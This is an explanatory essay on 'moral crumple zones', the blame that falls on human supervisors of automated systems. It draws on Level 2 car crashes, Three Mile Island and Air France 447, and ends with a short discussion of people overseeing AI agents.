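# Moral crumple zones and the blame placed on people who supervise automation

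## What supervising automation involves and how blame is assigned

A moral crumple zone is a human operator who absorbs the blame when a system they had limited control over fails. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, took the name from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision by crumpling. The operator is usually a supervisor, whose job is to watch an automated system and step in when it errs. Pilots supervise autopilots, test operators supervise experimental driverless cars from the driver's seat, and ordinary drivers supervise cars that steer themselves. More recently, people have begun to supervise AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps by acting on files, accounts or other software.

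Cars are the easiest example to start with because engineers and regulators have written down which parts of driving the machine does and which parts the person still does.

### What a Level 2 system leaves to the driver

The engineering body SAE International defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At Level 1 the car either steers or controls its speed. At Level 2 (partial automation) it does both, but the human must watch the road and be ready to act at any moment. At Level 3 the system does the driving and the human has to take over only on request.

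The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, describes Level 2 as "You drive, you monitor" in its chart *Levels of Automation*. It uses the same words for Level 0, where the car only gives warnings and intervenes briefly in emergencies. By this description, watching a car steer itself counts as driving. *Level of Driving Automation*, the law firm Simmons Wavelength's copy of SAE's table, lists the duties in more detail. The driver does whatever the system does not do, supervises it, decides when it is appropriate to have it on, and immediately performs the whole driving task whenever necessary. The moment when the supervisor must resume control is called the takeover.

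Suppose a woman is driving a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E on a quiet highway at night, using BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, in hands-free mode. For an hour, the car stays in the middle of its lane, keeps to the 75 mph she set and slows behind slower traffic. A camera on the steering column tracks her eyes. If she looks away from the road for five seconds straight, she gets a warning, and if she ignores enough warnings, the car brakes. Then there is a stopped car in her lane, some way ahead.

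Her own car may well not slow down. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, explains why in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Ford designed the cruise control so that above 65 mph it does not slow for a vehicle that the sensors have never detected moving. At long range the sensors can mistake a sign or an overpass for a stopped car, and Ford did not want cars to brake hard unnecessarily. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, does cover stationary vehicles, but it needs high confidence from radar and camera together. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation to reach that confidence at high speed in the dark. The owner's manual contains general warnings about the cruise control but does not mention the 65 mph rule.

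So the car may give no alarm when the driver needs to take over, and she has to notice the problem herself. At that speed, a clear view of 1,300 feet gives her about 12 seconds. If she needs two seconds to react and then brakes hard (at 0.7 g, say), the car takes roughly 490 feet to stop, so she must spot the problem within about the first seven seconds. Swerving takes less room. An attentive driver can respond in time. But a glance at the road of only 0.2 seconds resets Ford's five-second timer, so she could look down for almost five seconds, glance up, and look down for almost five more without an alert. The car would cover about 1,100 feet in that time.

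The example is close to a real crash in San Antonio, Texas, on February 24, 2024, though that driver had been driving for less than half an hour. He was following directions to a charging station on the car's screen. In the last five seconds, he looked at the screen for 1 to 1.6 seconds at a time, and his final glance at the road lasted 0.2 seconds. He had received two alerts in the half minute before the impact, the second with 8 seconds left. In the last five seconds, however, the monitoring system classed him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. Neither he nor the car braked. The driver of the stopped car, a Honda, died.

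### Four meanings of "responsible"

The word "responsible" has at least four senses, and arguments about automation go wrong when people shift from one sense to another. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) bases its list of senses on the work of the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

Porter and colleagues use a permissive test for whether someone caused the harm. Under it, something is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the result. In San Antonio, a plausible set includes the stopped Honda, the driver looking at the screen, and a cruise control that does not respond to stationary cars at that speed. All of these count as causes, and the test does not rank them.

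Someone may have had a duty to prevent the harm. The driver had a duty to watch the road, and Ford had duties as the designer of the car. Porter and colleagues add that a duty can itself be bad. They think it should be clearly stated, suited to the context, achievable with the person's abilities and support, and compatible with the person's other duties. Their example of an unachievable duty is requiring a person to take over an automated vehicle instantly.

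A person deserves blame for an outcome only if they caused it, could in practice have acted otherwise, could have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of a moral duty or of the care we expect people to show one another.

Finally, someone may owe a penalty or compensation. Criminal liability generally requires a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind, such as intention or recklessness. Porter and colleagues call negligence the workhorse of tort law (the law of civil wrongs) in common law countries. It requires that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the duty covered that kind of harm.

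A driver who has a stroke at the wheel can cause a death without deserving blame for it. Porter and colleagues treat causation as a necessary condition of liability, but *What's my role?* (2024) points to vicarious liability, where a party (typically an employer) answers for harm it did not help cause. The car can be a cause and can have a task, but on Porter and colleagues' account it cannot owe a moral or legal duty, deserve blame or be liable, so any blame or liability must fall on a person or an institution.

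### Who assigns blame

After an accident, several different bodies pass judgment, and they are not answering the same question.

| Who | Question | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| The public and the press | Who deserves the blame? | Damage to reputations, pressure on officials |
| Crash investigators | What caused this, and how can we prevent the next one? | A finding of probable cause, safety recommendations |
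| Prosecutors | Did someone commit a crime, and can we prove it? | Charges, then a plea or a trial |
| Civil juries | Who must compensate the victims, and how much? | Damages |
| Regulators | Is the product unsafe, or did its maker break the rules? | Recalls, fines, new rules |

Investigators' findings are the easiest to mistake for blame. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), the NTSB establishes facts and probable causes and does not determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame. Federal law also keeps its reports out of civil trials for damages. In the San Antonio crash, the NTSB gave the probable cause as the driver's failure to respond, due to distraction that stemmed from overreliance on the automation. It listed the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda only as a contributing factor, along with the Honda's position in the lane. Newspaper readers will easily take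 this finding about causes for a verdict against the driver, but all six of the NTSB's new recommendations went to Ford, NHTSA and the Department of Transportation.

Two of these bodies dealt with a second crash, which happened eight days later in Philadelphia. Another Mach-E in hands-free mode, traveling at 72 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit, hit two stopped cars and killed both their drivers. The NTSB found that the Mach-E's driver failed to respond because she was impaired by alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distracted, probably by her phone. It also found that Ford contributed to the crash by not properly tying its speed-limiting system to BlueCruise, which allowed such speeds in a work zone. Prosecutors charged the driver with DUI homicide, and Newsday reported in March 2026 that the case was still pending. Her defense might raise Ford's design, but Ford is not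 a defendant in that case.

Civil juries have more options than criminal courts, which must find a defendant guilty or not guilty. Victims can sue the driver for negligence and the maker over the product, usually by alleging a design defect (the product was unsafe as designed, even if it worked as intended) or a failure to warn (the maker did not adequately tell users or others of its dangers). Many courts then apply comparative fault, a rule that divides responsibility for an injury among the parties by percentage, so a jury can find both the driver and the maker at fault.

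Regulators depend heavily on what manufacturers tell them. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems, but Ford learned of the San Antonio crash only two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum. The NTSB concluded that NHTSA's data on such crashes is probably incomplete. The press works much faster than any of these bodies, and Elish argues that its early coverage shapes whom people hold responsible.

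### What counts as control

Whether a person deserves blame depends on whether they could have acted otherwise, so any argument about blame first needs a definition of control. A person has control over an outcome when they have the information, time, skill and means to change it.

A supervisor needs all four. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, warn about "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work, which only appear to give a supervisor the means to intervene. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* argues that any intervention a design relies on must leave the driver time to perceive the problem and react.

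Sterz and colleagues also make the stronger claim that an effective supervisor needs causal power over the system, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role, and that the first three together are enough for moral responsibility. If that is right, a well-meaning supervisor who is unable to prevent harm does not deserve blame for it. An organization could still give such a person the job. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe the result as an illusion of human control, in which people have the responsibility to prevent harm without the agency to do so.

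By this reckoning, the San Antonio driver had control and gave it up when he turned to the screen. He had a steering wheel, a brake pedal and the skill to use them. The road was straight and lit, and the NTSB concluded that he had adequate opportunity to see the Honda and begin to avoid it. The manual did not include the 65 mph rule, but it did include an instruction to keep his eyes on the road.

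On the other reading, he was already out of the loop when the Honda came into view, meaning that he had lost track of what the system was doing and could not respond in time. If long stretches of smooth automation reliably put people in that state, which experiments on attention can test, then the job itself took away part of his control. Sterz and colleagues' condition of self-control requires that a supervisor be in a position to keep paying attention, and they doubt that this holds when the work is so dull that a normal person cannot help drifting off. Much of the dispute over blame is about whether a supervisor who is out of the loop did something wrong or suffered a predictable effect of the work.

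### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers and lawyers describe the human's position as "in the loop" or "on the loop", and the difference affects how blame is assigned. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define the terms by the person's causal role. A process with a human in the loop produces no decision without that person's contribution, while a process with a human on the loop runs by default and the person can stop or change it. The same person can be both, as when a Level 2 driver is in the loop for choosing the destination and on the loop for steering.

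The usual check on an AI agent is an approval prompt, which requests the user's permission before the agent takes an action. A user who instead lets the agent run and watches what it does is "on the loop". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates approval of each decision as the strongest but slowest form of control, and warns that it becomes rubber-stamping when there are many decisions to approve. It calls approval of every action impossible for an agent that plans and acts over a long task. Watching is also difficult, because the supervisor needs some signal that separates a bad action from a merely unusual one.

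Being in the loop or on the loop does not guarantee oversight. Baum and Laux describe a person in the loop who must click "approve" on every decision and does so without exercising any judgment. That click still affects how blame is assigned afterward. If a supervisor on the loop fails to step in, the case against them rests on a duty to intervene, and one can ask whether that duty was achievable. A supervisor in the loop has acted, often with a time-stamped record, and the harm could not have happened without that action. Causal responsibility is then easy to prove, even if the person had neither the information nor the time to judge what they were approving.

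There are four main views of such cases. Elish argues that supervisors take the blame for systems they barely control. On a more traditional view, a driver who agreed to watch the road is to blame for not watching it. On a third view, makers are responsible for misuse they could foresee, regardless of the warnings they gave or what their customers agreed to. Finally, some writers worry about the opposite of a crumple zone, in which people escape blame by blaming the machine.

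## The view that supervisors are blamed for systems they barely control

Elish's argument grew out of the history of the autopilot. As engineers automated more of flying, newspapers described the equipment more as a replacement for the pilot than as a tool. In 1947 a US military plane flew from Newfoundland to England on a program stored on punched cards, and *Time* reported that most of the crew had little to do and read books. Elish and Hwang (2015), in *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, studied how this affected legal responsibility in the United States. They reasoned that the equipment's designers should have taken on more of the liability for crashes, but found that pilots and airlines kept most of it.

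Elish's 2019 paper turns this finding into a general argument. Engineers move control of a task from a person to a machine, but the rules and habits for deciding who is responsible don't change, so the person at the controls is still held responsible. When the system fails, that person takes the blame for choices that designers, managers and regulators made long before.

### Autopilots in court

A federal regulation makes the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, and its wording has stayed the same for decades even as cockpits have changed. Elish and Hwang write that the pilot is responsible whether he uses the autopilot, leaves it off, misuses it, or makes a mistake because it gave him faulty information. In *Klein v. United States* (1975), a small plane crashed while trying to land in the turbulence behind a large jet. The plaintiff blamed air traffic control,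 but the court blamed the pilot for not switching on an autopilot that would have corrected for the turbulence. In *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta* (1962), the plaintiff argued that a crew had switched off the autopilot by accident because the switch had no guard. The court held that the warning in the equipment manual effectively served as a guard.

Courts treated cruise control the same way. In 1969 a New Jersey man appealed a speeding ticket, arguing that the cruise control had been driving. The court ruled that a motorist who entrusts his car to an automatic device is still driving it.

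Elish and Hwang call a supervisor blamed for a system they barely control a "liability sponge", someone who takes on liability for actions spread across the whole system. They suggest that pilot error is the explanation most convenient for everyone except the pilot, and that people tend to overrate machines and underrate other people.

The court cases are weaker evidence for this view than the regulation is. The pilot in *Klein* was flying without the autopilot, so he had plenty of control, and his fault lay in choosing not to use it. In *Nelson v. American Airlines* (1968), an autopilot malfunction made the plane lurch and injured a passenger, but she sued the airline, and an appeals court overturned a jury verdict in the airline's favor. An airline chooses and maintains its own equipment, so it is a poor example of someone blamed for a system they barely control. Manufacturers sometimes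 lose too, as when a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against Piper Aircraft over an autopilot that malfunctioned. Elish and Hwang call the early cases mixed, and plaintiffs rarely beat autopilot makers partly because crashes destroy evidence.

One could also object that the operator accepted the risk by choosing to use the machine. Elish and Hwang reply that a car buyer, unlike a pilot, has no special training and cannot judge how risky the system is. Her information comes mostly from marketing, which tends to present the system as a better driver than she is. The manufacturer has the performance data and can change the design most cheaply. Elish and Hwang would therefore hold manufacturers strictly liable (liable without proof of negligence) when a system works as designed but not as its user expected, unless the manufacturer had made clear to the user how the system worked.

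### What the control room at Three Mile Island did not show

Three Mile Island is a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania whose second reactor partly melted down on March 28, 1979. At about 4 a.m., two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carries heat away from the reactor's own cooling water. The reactor shut itself down as designed, and a backup water supply started, but someone had left its valves closed after a test two days earlier. Meanwhile, a relief valve that had released pressure jammed open, so cooling water drained out.

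The control room had no direct gauge for the level of cooling water. Operators had to infer it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off pumps that had come on automatically. For more than sixteen hours the reactor did not get enough cooling, and over a third of its core melted.

The control room had indicator lights for the closed valves, though Elish writes that no indicator showed their position. Operators testified that a maintenance tag hung over one of the lights, and a shift supervisor testified that the room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. Some of the fault therefore lies with the people who ran the control room rather than those who designed it, though not with the operators on shift that night.

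Less than two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error." An Associated Press story that May began with the operators, who had made a small accident much worse because they misunderstood the state of the reactor. Only its closing lines mentioned that poor control room design makes such misunderstandings likely.

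The President's Commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, called inappropriate operator action the major factor in making the accident serious. It also listed reasons why the operators had acted that way, including poor training, unclear procedures and the design of the control room, and considered such an accident "eventually inevitable" given these deficiencies. According to the President's Commission, an official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to act wrongly in this kind of incident. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority had analyzed the confusing combination of a rising water level and falling pressure more than a year before the accident, but nobody warned the utilities.

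### Air France 447 and the autopilot that met its specification

On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked the pitot tubes, the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without those readings, so it disconnected, and two copilots had to take over while the captain was out of the cockpit.

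The flight computers also switched to a mode called Alternate Law, in which they no longer prevented stalls. A plane stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold it up, and in normal mode the computers override any input that would cause this. One of the copilots pulled the stick back, the plane climbed, and a recorded voice announced a stall. A basic rule of flying is to point the nose down in a stall, but he kept pulling back.

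The cockpit's design made this mistake hard to notice and undo. The control sticks gave neither pilot any feedback about what the other was doing, and for a time one pushed forward while the other pulled back. Once the angle reached 41 degrees, the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. If a pilot then correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the probes froze.

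American news coverage of the investigators' final report in 2012 focused on the crew. CNN said the pilots did not know how to react and lost "cognitive control of the situation". Airbus had known about the icing problem and had begun replacing the probes, but this plane still had the old ones. CNN did not mention that Airbus knew about the problem or was replacing the probes until the second half of its story.

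Elish attributes this blame to regulation as well as careless reporting. Regulators certify an autopilot as a piece of equipment and check, among other things, whether it gives the pilot enough time to take over. US guidance from 2011 assumes that a pilot who has recognized a malfunction takes three seconds to start correcting it in climb, cruise or descent, and one second while maneuvering or on approach. The plane must still be safe at the end of that delay. Elish and Hwang know of no studies that support those figures.

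Suppose an autopilot disconnects because it has lost its airspeed readings, and gives the pilot the specified time to take over. It has done what its certificate requires, so officially it has not malfunctioned. If the plane crashes anyway, the pilot is the only remaining part of the system that could have failed. Elish argues that the main causes of the crash lay in the interaction between the crew and the automation, which no certificate covers.

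The three-second figure comes from guidance for small airplanes and does not apply to Flight 447, because regulators certify the A330 under other rules. But the reasoning does not depend on the number, and it applies outside aviation. A Level 2 car traveling at 75 mph can also be working as specified when it fails to brake for a stopped vehicle.

Courts can look beyond the specification, however. On May 21, nearly seventeen years after the crash, the Paris court of appeal (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026) convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum. It criticized Airbus for a cockpit display that did not explain the source of the failure in its first seconds, when an explanation would have helped the crew react correctly. It also found that Airbus had underestimated the seriousness of losing airspeed readings, had not introduced a stall recovery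 procedure in time, and had been slow to inform airlines. Air France had not trained its crews for the situation. The court rejected the defense's argument that the pilots' errors alone caused the crash.

DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) quotes the court as holding the companies "solely and entirely responsible". The court's own summary is more measured, describing each fault as an indirect but certain contribution to the deaths. Investigating judges had dismissed the case in 2019, and a trial court had acquitted both companies in 2023. According to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026), the trial court found some errors of "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link to the crash. The guilty ruling is not final, since Airbus announced an appeal to the Court of Cassation in *AF447 Flight* (2026) and Air France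 is also appealing.

The convictions support Elish's reading of the crash, since the court found serious faults behind the pilots' mistakes. They also suggest that blame can move away from the human operator again if someone presses the case for long enough. SNPL, the French pilots' union, joined the proceedings as a civil party and said in *Crash du vol AF447* (2026) that it had always considered it unacceptable to place sole responsibility on the pilots. Few other supervisors of automation have a union to argue their side for that long.

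### When a crumple zone does not form

Elish does not think every automated system produces a crumple zone, and gives the Therac-25 as a counterexample. This computerized radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the mid-1980s. If a technician quickly typed a certain wrong series of commands, the machine released radiation but displayed an error indicating that it had not, so the technician gave the dose again. Although a technician had made the typing mistake and repeated the dose, the *New York Times* blamed a "Computer Mistake" in a headline, and the manufacturer faced numerous lawsuits.

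Elish identifies several differences between the Therac-25 overdoses and the other two accidents. The overdoses became public nearly two years after the first one, when inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault, whereas crumple zones are likely to form immediately after a highly publicized accident. The technicians' only sign that anything was wrong was that patients reported pain. The operators at Three Mile Island knew that something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to correct it, and the Air France pilots had enough information but were in a poor position to act on it. The Therac-25 also did not do what its designers intended, while the systems at the plant and on the plane largely did, apart from a jammed valve and some frozen probes.

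Three accidents are not many to draw conditions from, and other cases fit those conditions imperfectly. In the 2018 Tempe crash, which Elish also discusses, the software in an experimental Uber car misclassified the pedestrian the car killed, so that system did not work as intended either. The delay over the Therac-25 also had other causes. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) write in *Unsafe at any AUC* that people ignored or discounted the incidents because of overconfidence in the design and poor risk assessment by operators and regulators. On Elish's account, trust in the machine makes people blame the operator, but here it seems to have kept them from looking for anyone to blame.

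A supervisor who could have done nothing is an implausible culprit, so people look elsewhere. They blame those who had some control and could, at least on paper, have prevented the accident. This is a problem for the theory, because those people are also the most likely to deserve some of the blame.

### More than a scapegoat

Elish says that a moral crumple zone, unlike the usual scapegoating, can form by accident, through the ordinary work of people who have nothing against the operator. One official writes a rule that makes the pilot responsible, another certifies the autopilot separately from the person who uses it, and a reporter on deadline quotes the first available account of "human error". A car's crumple zone protects the person inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation by leaving the operator to take the blame. This can be dangerous as well as unfair,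 because people have little reason to fix a machine they believe was not at fault.

Elish accepts that operators make errors. She writes that the operators' actions at Three Mile Island led to the accident and made it worse, and that the Air France pilots should have had the knowledge and time to recover. She also credits automation with making air travel significantly safer, and doesn't claim that it is less safe overall. She focuses on how people perceive blame, mainly in the United States, and leaves aside theories of legal liability.

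That last limit is hard to maintain, because her definition of a crumple zone includes legal as well as moral responsibility, and her account of Flight 447 relies on a federal regulation that courts enforce. She also suggests that perceptions of fault influence formal decisions through the press and official accident reports. The French convictions are some evidence against that suggestion, though they do not refute a theory about public perception.

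### Telling misplaced blame from deserved blame

Showing that blame is misplaced requires knowing where it belonged. Elish establishes that the operators had limited control and that newspapers focused on them, and infers that they took more than their share of the blame. Elish describes the accidents as "not entirely in their control", but that is true of nearly every mistake people make at work, and nobody has complete control over an accident with many causes. Airbus's engineers, for example, did not control the weather or the copilot's actions.

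The evidence from the press is also thin. Elish quotes a few telling headlines and stories but does not measure how the coverage as a whole divided the blame. A story can also blame the operators without excusing anyone else. The Kemeny commission, for example, faulted the operators, the utility, the equipment suppliers and the regulator in a single paragraph.

A supervisor's control consists of information, time, skill and the means to act, and it is more useful to ask about each separately. The operators at Three Mile Island had working pumps but misleading information. They reduced the flow of cooling water, which would have been reasonable if the reactor had held too much water. Most of the blame placed on them therefore looks misplaced, unless they should have doubted the readings.

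Flight 447 is a harder case. More than a minute after the pilots took over from the autopilot, the plane was still above 30,000 feet and they could still have saved it. They had working controls and, Elish says, enough information, but they seem to have lacked skill in this particular situation. In a passage that FlightGlobal quotes, France's air accident investigators, the BEA, attributed one pilot's excessive inputs to startle and emotional shock when the autopilot disconnected. They added that a lack of training in high-altitude handling amplified the problem. If the airline should have provided that training, the pilots' lack of skill is partly the airline's fault.

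One test is whether most competent people would have made the same mistake in the same position. If so, the problem is probably the position. Three Mile Island looks like such a case, because at least one official had predicted that operators would go wrong. Flight 447 does not fit as well, because Air France crews had repeatedly met the same kind of icing in 2008 and 2009, and had survived and reported it. This counts against the copilots, though not conclusively, since the earlier crews may have lost their readings for less time or in better conditions. It also counts against the airline, which had the reports. The most plausible conclusion, though a hard one to prove, is that the crew deserved some blame and at first received too much.

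Elish also told MIT Technology Review that regulators should consider whether a system's design sets its human operators up for failure or success. For self-driving cars, that includes whether the safety driver's role is reasonable, which research on vigilance can help to answer. Regulators can ask this before anyone crashes and change the job if necessary. The answer is less useful to a jury, because a person can do a badly designed job carelessly, and the jury must still judge what one person did on one night.

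### Warnings that nobody acts on

Kroll and colleagues recently extended the idea to AI. They criticize organizations that put a person in the loop instead of working out whether a tool is suitable for the task. In their example, a medical chatbot recommends medicines that a patient should not take, and the nurse whose job has become catching such errors is blamed. They add that such tools often don't give professionals the information they need to manage the risk. They compare this with the early days of factory automation, when owners and machine designers blamed injuries on misuse by workers. Designers eventually adopted the principle that machines should be built so that work cannot continue until the worker has taken any action essential to safety.

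The meaning of the term has also begun to change. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) uses *moral crumple zone* for cases where regulations treat AI agents as entities that decide or understand, so that accountability passes to a "non-existent subject". This nearly reverses Elish's meaning, because the machine takes the blame and people escape it, whereas Elish describes a person who takes blame that belongs partly to others.

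Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, object that Elish's account misses what happens before anything fails. Many AI systems seem reliable because data annotators, content moderators and junior operators continually correct the systems' mistakes, and the AI gets the credit. When these workers flag an error, organizations treat the report as a training signal rather than a professional judgment. Medsker and Virmani call this epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for denying someone credibility as a source of knowledge because of their social or organizational position.

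People who hold this view also describe moral injury, the harm people suffer when an institution forces them to witness or take part in wrongs they cannot prevent. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a report on robot swarms in crisis management, says that operators can suffer moral injury whether or not they used good judgment or broke any rule. If so, clearing an operator of blame after an accident may not undo the harm.

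Medsker and Virmani give no figures for how often organizations discount workers' reports. Denying workers credit is also a different wrong from blaming them unfairly, though it can lead to unfair blame. If nobody records the errors a supervisor catches, an error she misses looks like a lapse by someone who only had to watch a reliable machine.

Air France 447 is a documented example of an employer failing to act properly on workers' warnings, although the workers were airline pilots and the machine was not an AI. Crews had reported the icing before the crash. The Paris court found that Air France handled those safety reports badly and did not give its pilots the information they needed, and it counted this among the airline's criminal faults.

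## The view that a driver who agreed to watch the road is to blame for not watching

Pilots and plant operators mostly work with the equipment their employers give them, but the owner of a car with a Level 2 system bought the car, switched the system on and can switch it off whenever she likes. On the traditional view, if she stops watching the road and hits someone, she is to blame, even if a better system would have braked for her.

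### A job the driver chose

Suppose a man at a swimming pool offers to watch a friend's toddler for half an hour. He looks at his phone, and the child falls in. It is no excuse that watching a toddler is dull, or that nothing happened for the first 25 minutes. He took the job, his friend relied on him, and the job existed because of the small chance that something would go wrong.

In *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety*, Tesla (2024) writes that it notifies drivers of their responsibility when using Autopilot, its Level 2 system, and that they agree to monitor the system and can disengage it at any time. In 2016, owners had to acknowledge that Autopilot was new technology in a "public beta phase" before they could enable it. Each time they used it, the car reminded them to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. *Tesla's use of the phrase "beta test"* points out that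 beta testers can hardly complain that they weren't warned about bugs.

Many people click through such notices without reading them, but the argument doesn't depend on the click. In 2019 George McGee's Tesla ran a stop sign in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car, killing a woman who was standing beside it. He later testified that he had not read all of Tesla's statements but knew the car was his responsibility. The duty to watch the road is also older than Autopilot, and drivers owe it whether or not a manufacturer reminds them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal in that case, treats the driver's ultimate responsibility for avoiding a crash as common sense. (Whether warnings protect a manufacturer in court is a separate question.)

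The case against the driver is especially strong when someone else gets hurt. Naibel Benavides Leon, who died in Key Largo, had not bought a Tesla or accepted any terms. Drivers who endanger strangers for their own convenience owe those strangers some care, and are often the last people who can protect them.

However, bystanders did not agree to the manufacturer's choices either. Consumer Reports' *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Beta Software Used on Public Roads Lacks Safeguards* criticized Tesla for using owners as beta testers and "putting others on the road at risk". The bystanders' lack of consent is a reason to demand care from everyone who exposes them to danger, not only the driver.

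A more serious difficulty is that a new owner may not know what she is agreeing to. The man at the pool knows what watching a child is like, but the owner, who knows she has to pay attention, may not know that this could get harder as the car gets better at driving. When consumer groups objected to the name Autopilot, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied that aircraft autopilots also require an alert pilot. The Los Angeles Times (2016) answered, as Elish and Hwang do, that pilots have training.

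### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

A very drunk driver may be unable to react when a child runs into the road. Almost everyone would still blame him for hitting the child, because he chose to drink and then drive, even though people are normally excused when they cannot do otherwise. Philosophers call this reasoning tracing. Someone who could not have prevented a harm when it happened can still deserve blame for it if their inability traces back to an earlier choice.

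An earlier choice can make a person blameworthy for a later failure only if they made it freely, it was careless or wrong given what they knew, and they could have foreseen that it might lead to this kind of harm. A driver whose drink someone secretly spiked does not meet these conditions, even if he is as drunk as a driver who chose to drink.

Tracing directly answers the claim that supervisors who are out of the loop have no control. They may have none in the last five seconds before a crash, but they may have had plenty ten minutes earlier.

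In a hypothetical case, two drivers are using the same Level 2 system at 70 mph. The first picks up her phone to answer a message. The second keeps her eyes on the road, but after an uneventful hour she is absorbed in thoughts about an argument at work. Each hits a stopped car that an attentive driver would have avoided.

Blaming the first driver barely requires tracing, because she made her choice only seconds before the crash. She knew she was looking away, and she could easily have foreseen the danger.

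The driver's best excuse is that she expected the car to cope. According to Electrek's *Tesla (TSLA) is found liable in fatal Autopilot crash*, McGee, who had been looking for a dropped phone, made a similar excuse in court. He testified that he thought Autopilot would help him if he made a mistake, and added, "I do feel like it failed me." Such a mistaken belief reduces blame only if it was reasonable, which depends partly on what the manufacturer told its customers. Even then, it is a reason to expect help only with an accidental lapse, and picking up a phone to answer a message is deliberate.

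The second driver never decided to stop paying attention. People often notice that their minds have wandered only when they return to the task, and a camera tracking her eyes would detect nothing wrong. Any blame must therefore rest on her decision to switch the system on or leave it on.

Whether the driver is to blame may depend partly on whether she could have foreseen that her attention would drift. Elish cites research finding that pilots' awareness generally decreases as automation increases. An ordinary car buyer is unlikely to have heard of it, but she can learn the same thing from experience. If she has noticed her attention drifting on several earlier trips, she has good reason to expect it again, and she could steer for herself for a while or take a break. A lapse that might be excusable in her first week with the car might therefore be careless in her second year.

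It is also unclear whether switching the system on was careless. Drinking made the drunk driver more dangerous, and brewers don't claim that it improves driving. Tesla, however, tells its customers that they are safer with Autopilot on. If the second driver reasonably believed this, her choice seemed prudent, and we can't use tracing to blame her for it.

So tracing supports blaming the driver with the phone and, to some extent, the driver who ignores a known habit of drifting off, but not a newcomer whose mind wanders.

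Most known crashes seem to involve drivers who were doing something else. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* states that every fatal Autopilot crash has involved a distracted driver, and its two examples of distraction both involve phones. But investigators can detect phone use much more easily than a wandering mind, so drivers whose attention drifted are probably underrepresented.

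### Would drivers watch less if nobody blamed them?

Blame may also be useful because it makes people careful. If drivers knew that the manufacturer would answer for any crash, some would presumably pay less attention, and other road users would suffer. InsideEVs' *Tesla Pens Letter To US Senators Defending Its Autopilot & FSD Beta* gives owners several reasons to behave well, since they could otherwise lose access to the software, destroy an expensive car or go to prison for hurting someone.

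Blame could plausibly give drivers a reason to watch the road, but they already have a stronger one, which is that they might die. That risk has not kept every driver watching. Joshua Brown, who died in a Tesla on Autopilot in Florida in 2016, had his hands on the wheel for just 25 seconds of a 37-minute period, according to Fortune (2017), though hands on the wheel are only a rough sign of attention. If fear of death doesn't keep drivers watching, it is hard to see why fear of blame would add much.

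One possible reply is that people discount rare disasters and respond better to small, certain penalties. Tesla had such a penalty, a "strikeout" that disabled Autopilot when a driver kept ignoring its warnings. According to Marquette Law School, McGee received 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned his car, including one on the drive that ended in the crash. But he could restore Autopilot by shifting into park and back into drive. His record is therefore evidence that very weak penalties don't work, and an expert for the victims argued that a longer wait would have prevented the crash.

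The threat of blame can only affect what people decide to do. It might persuade the first driver to leave her phone alone, or the second to turn the system off after an hour, but it cannot stop the second driver's mind from wandering.

Deterrence is also a reason to penalize people, but it doesn't show that they deserve blame. Punishing someone who could not have done any better might still frighten others into being careful. The same reasoning applies to manufacturers, who can change the design of every car they sell. But the U.S. Chamber of Commerce worries that a manufacturer could limit its liability by offering no driver assistance at all. That would do harm if the systems save lives, so the force of this objection depends largely on how good the evidence for their safety is.

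### What Tesla and Musk told drivers

When Tesla released Autopilot in October 2015, Musk said, "The driver cannot abdicate responsibility." *Tesla's coolest new feature has a huge problem* (Snyder, 2015) reports that he then added, "That will come at some point in the future." Elish records that he also said the car was almost at the point where drivers could take their hands off the wheel. In its press release, Tesla promised relief from "the most tedious and potentially dangerous aspects of road travel" but told drivers that they were still responsible for the car. Consumer Reports thought this combination was likely to confuse people.

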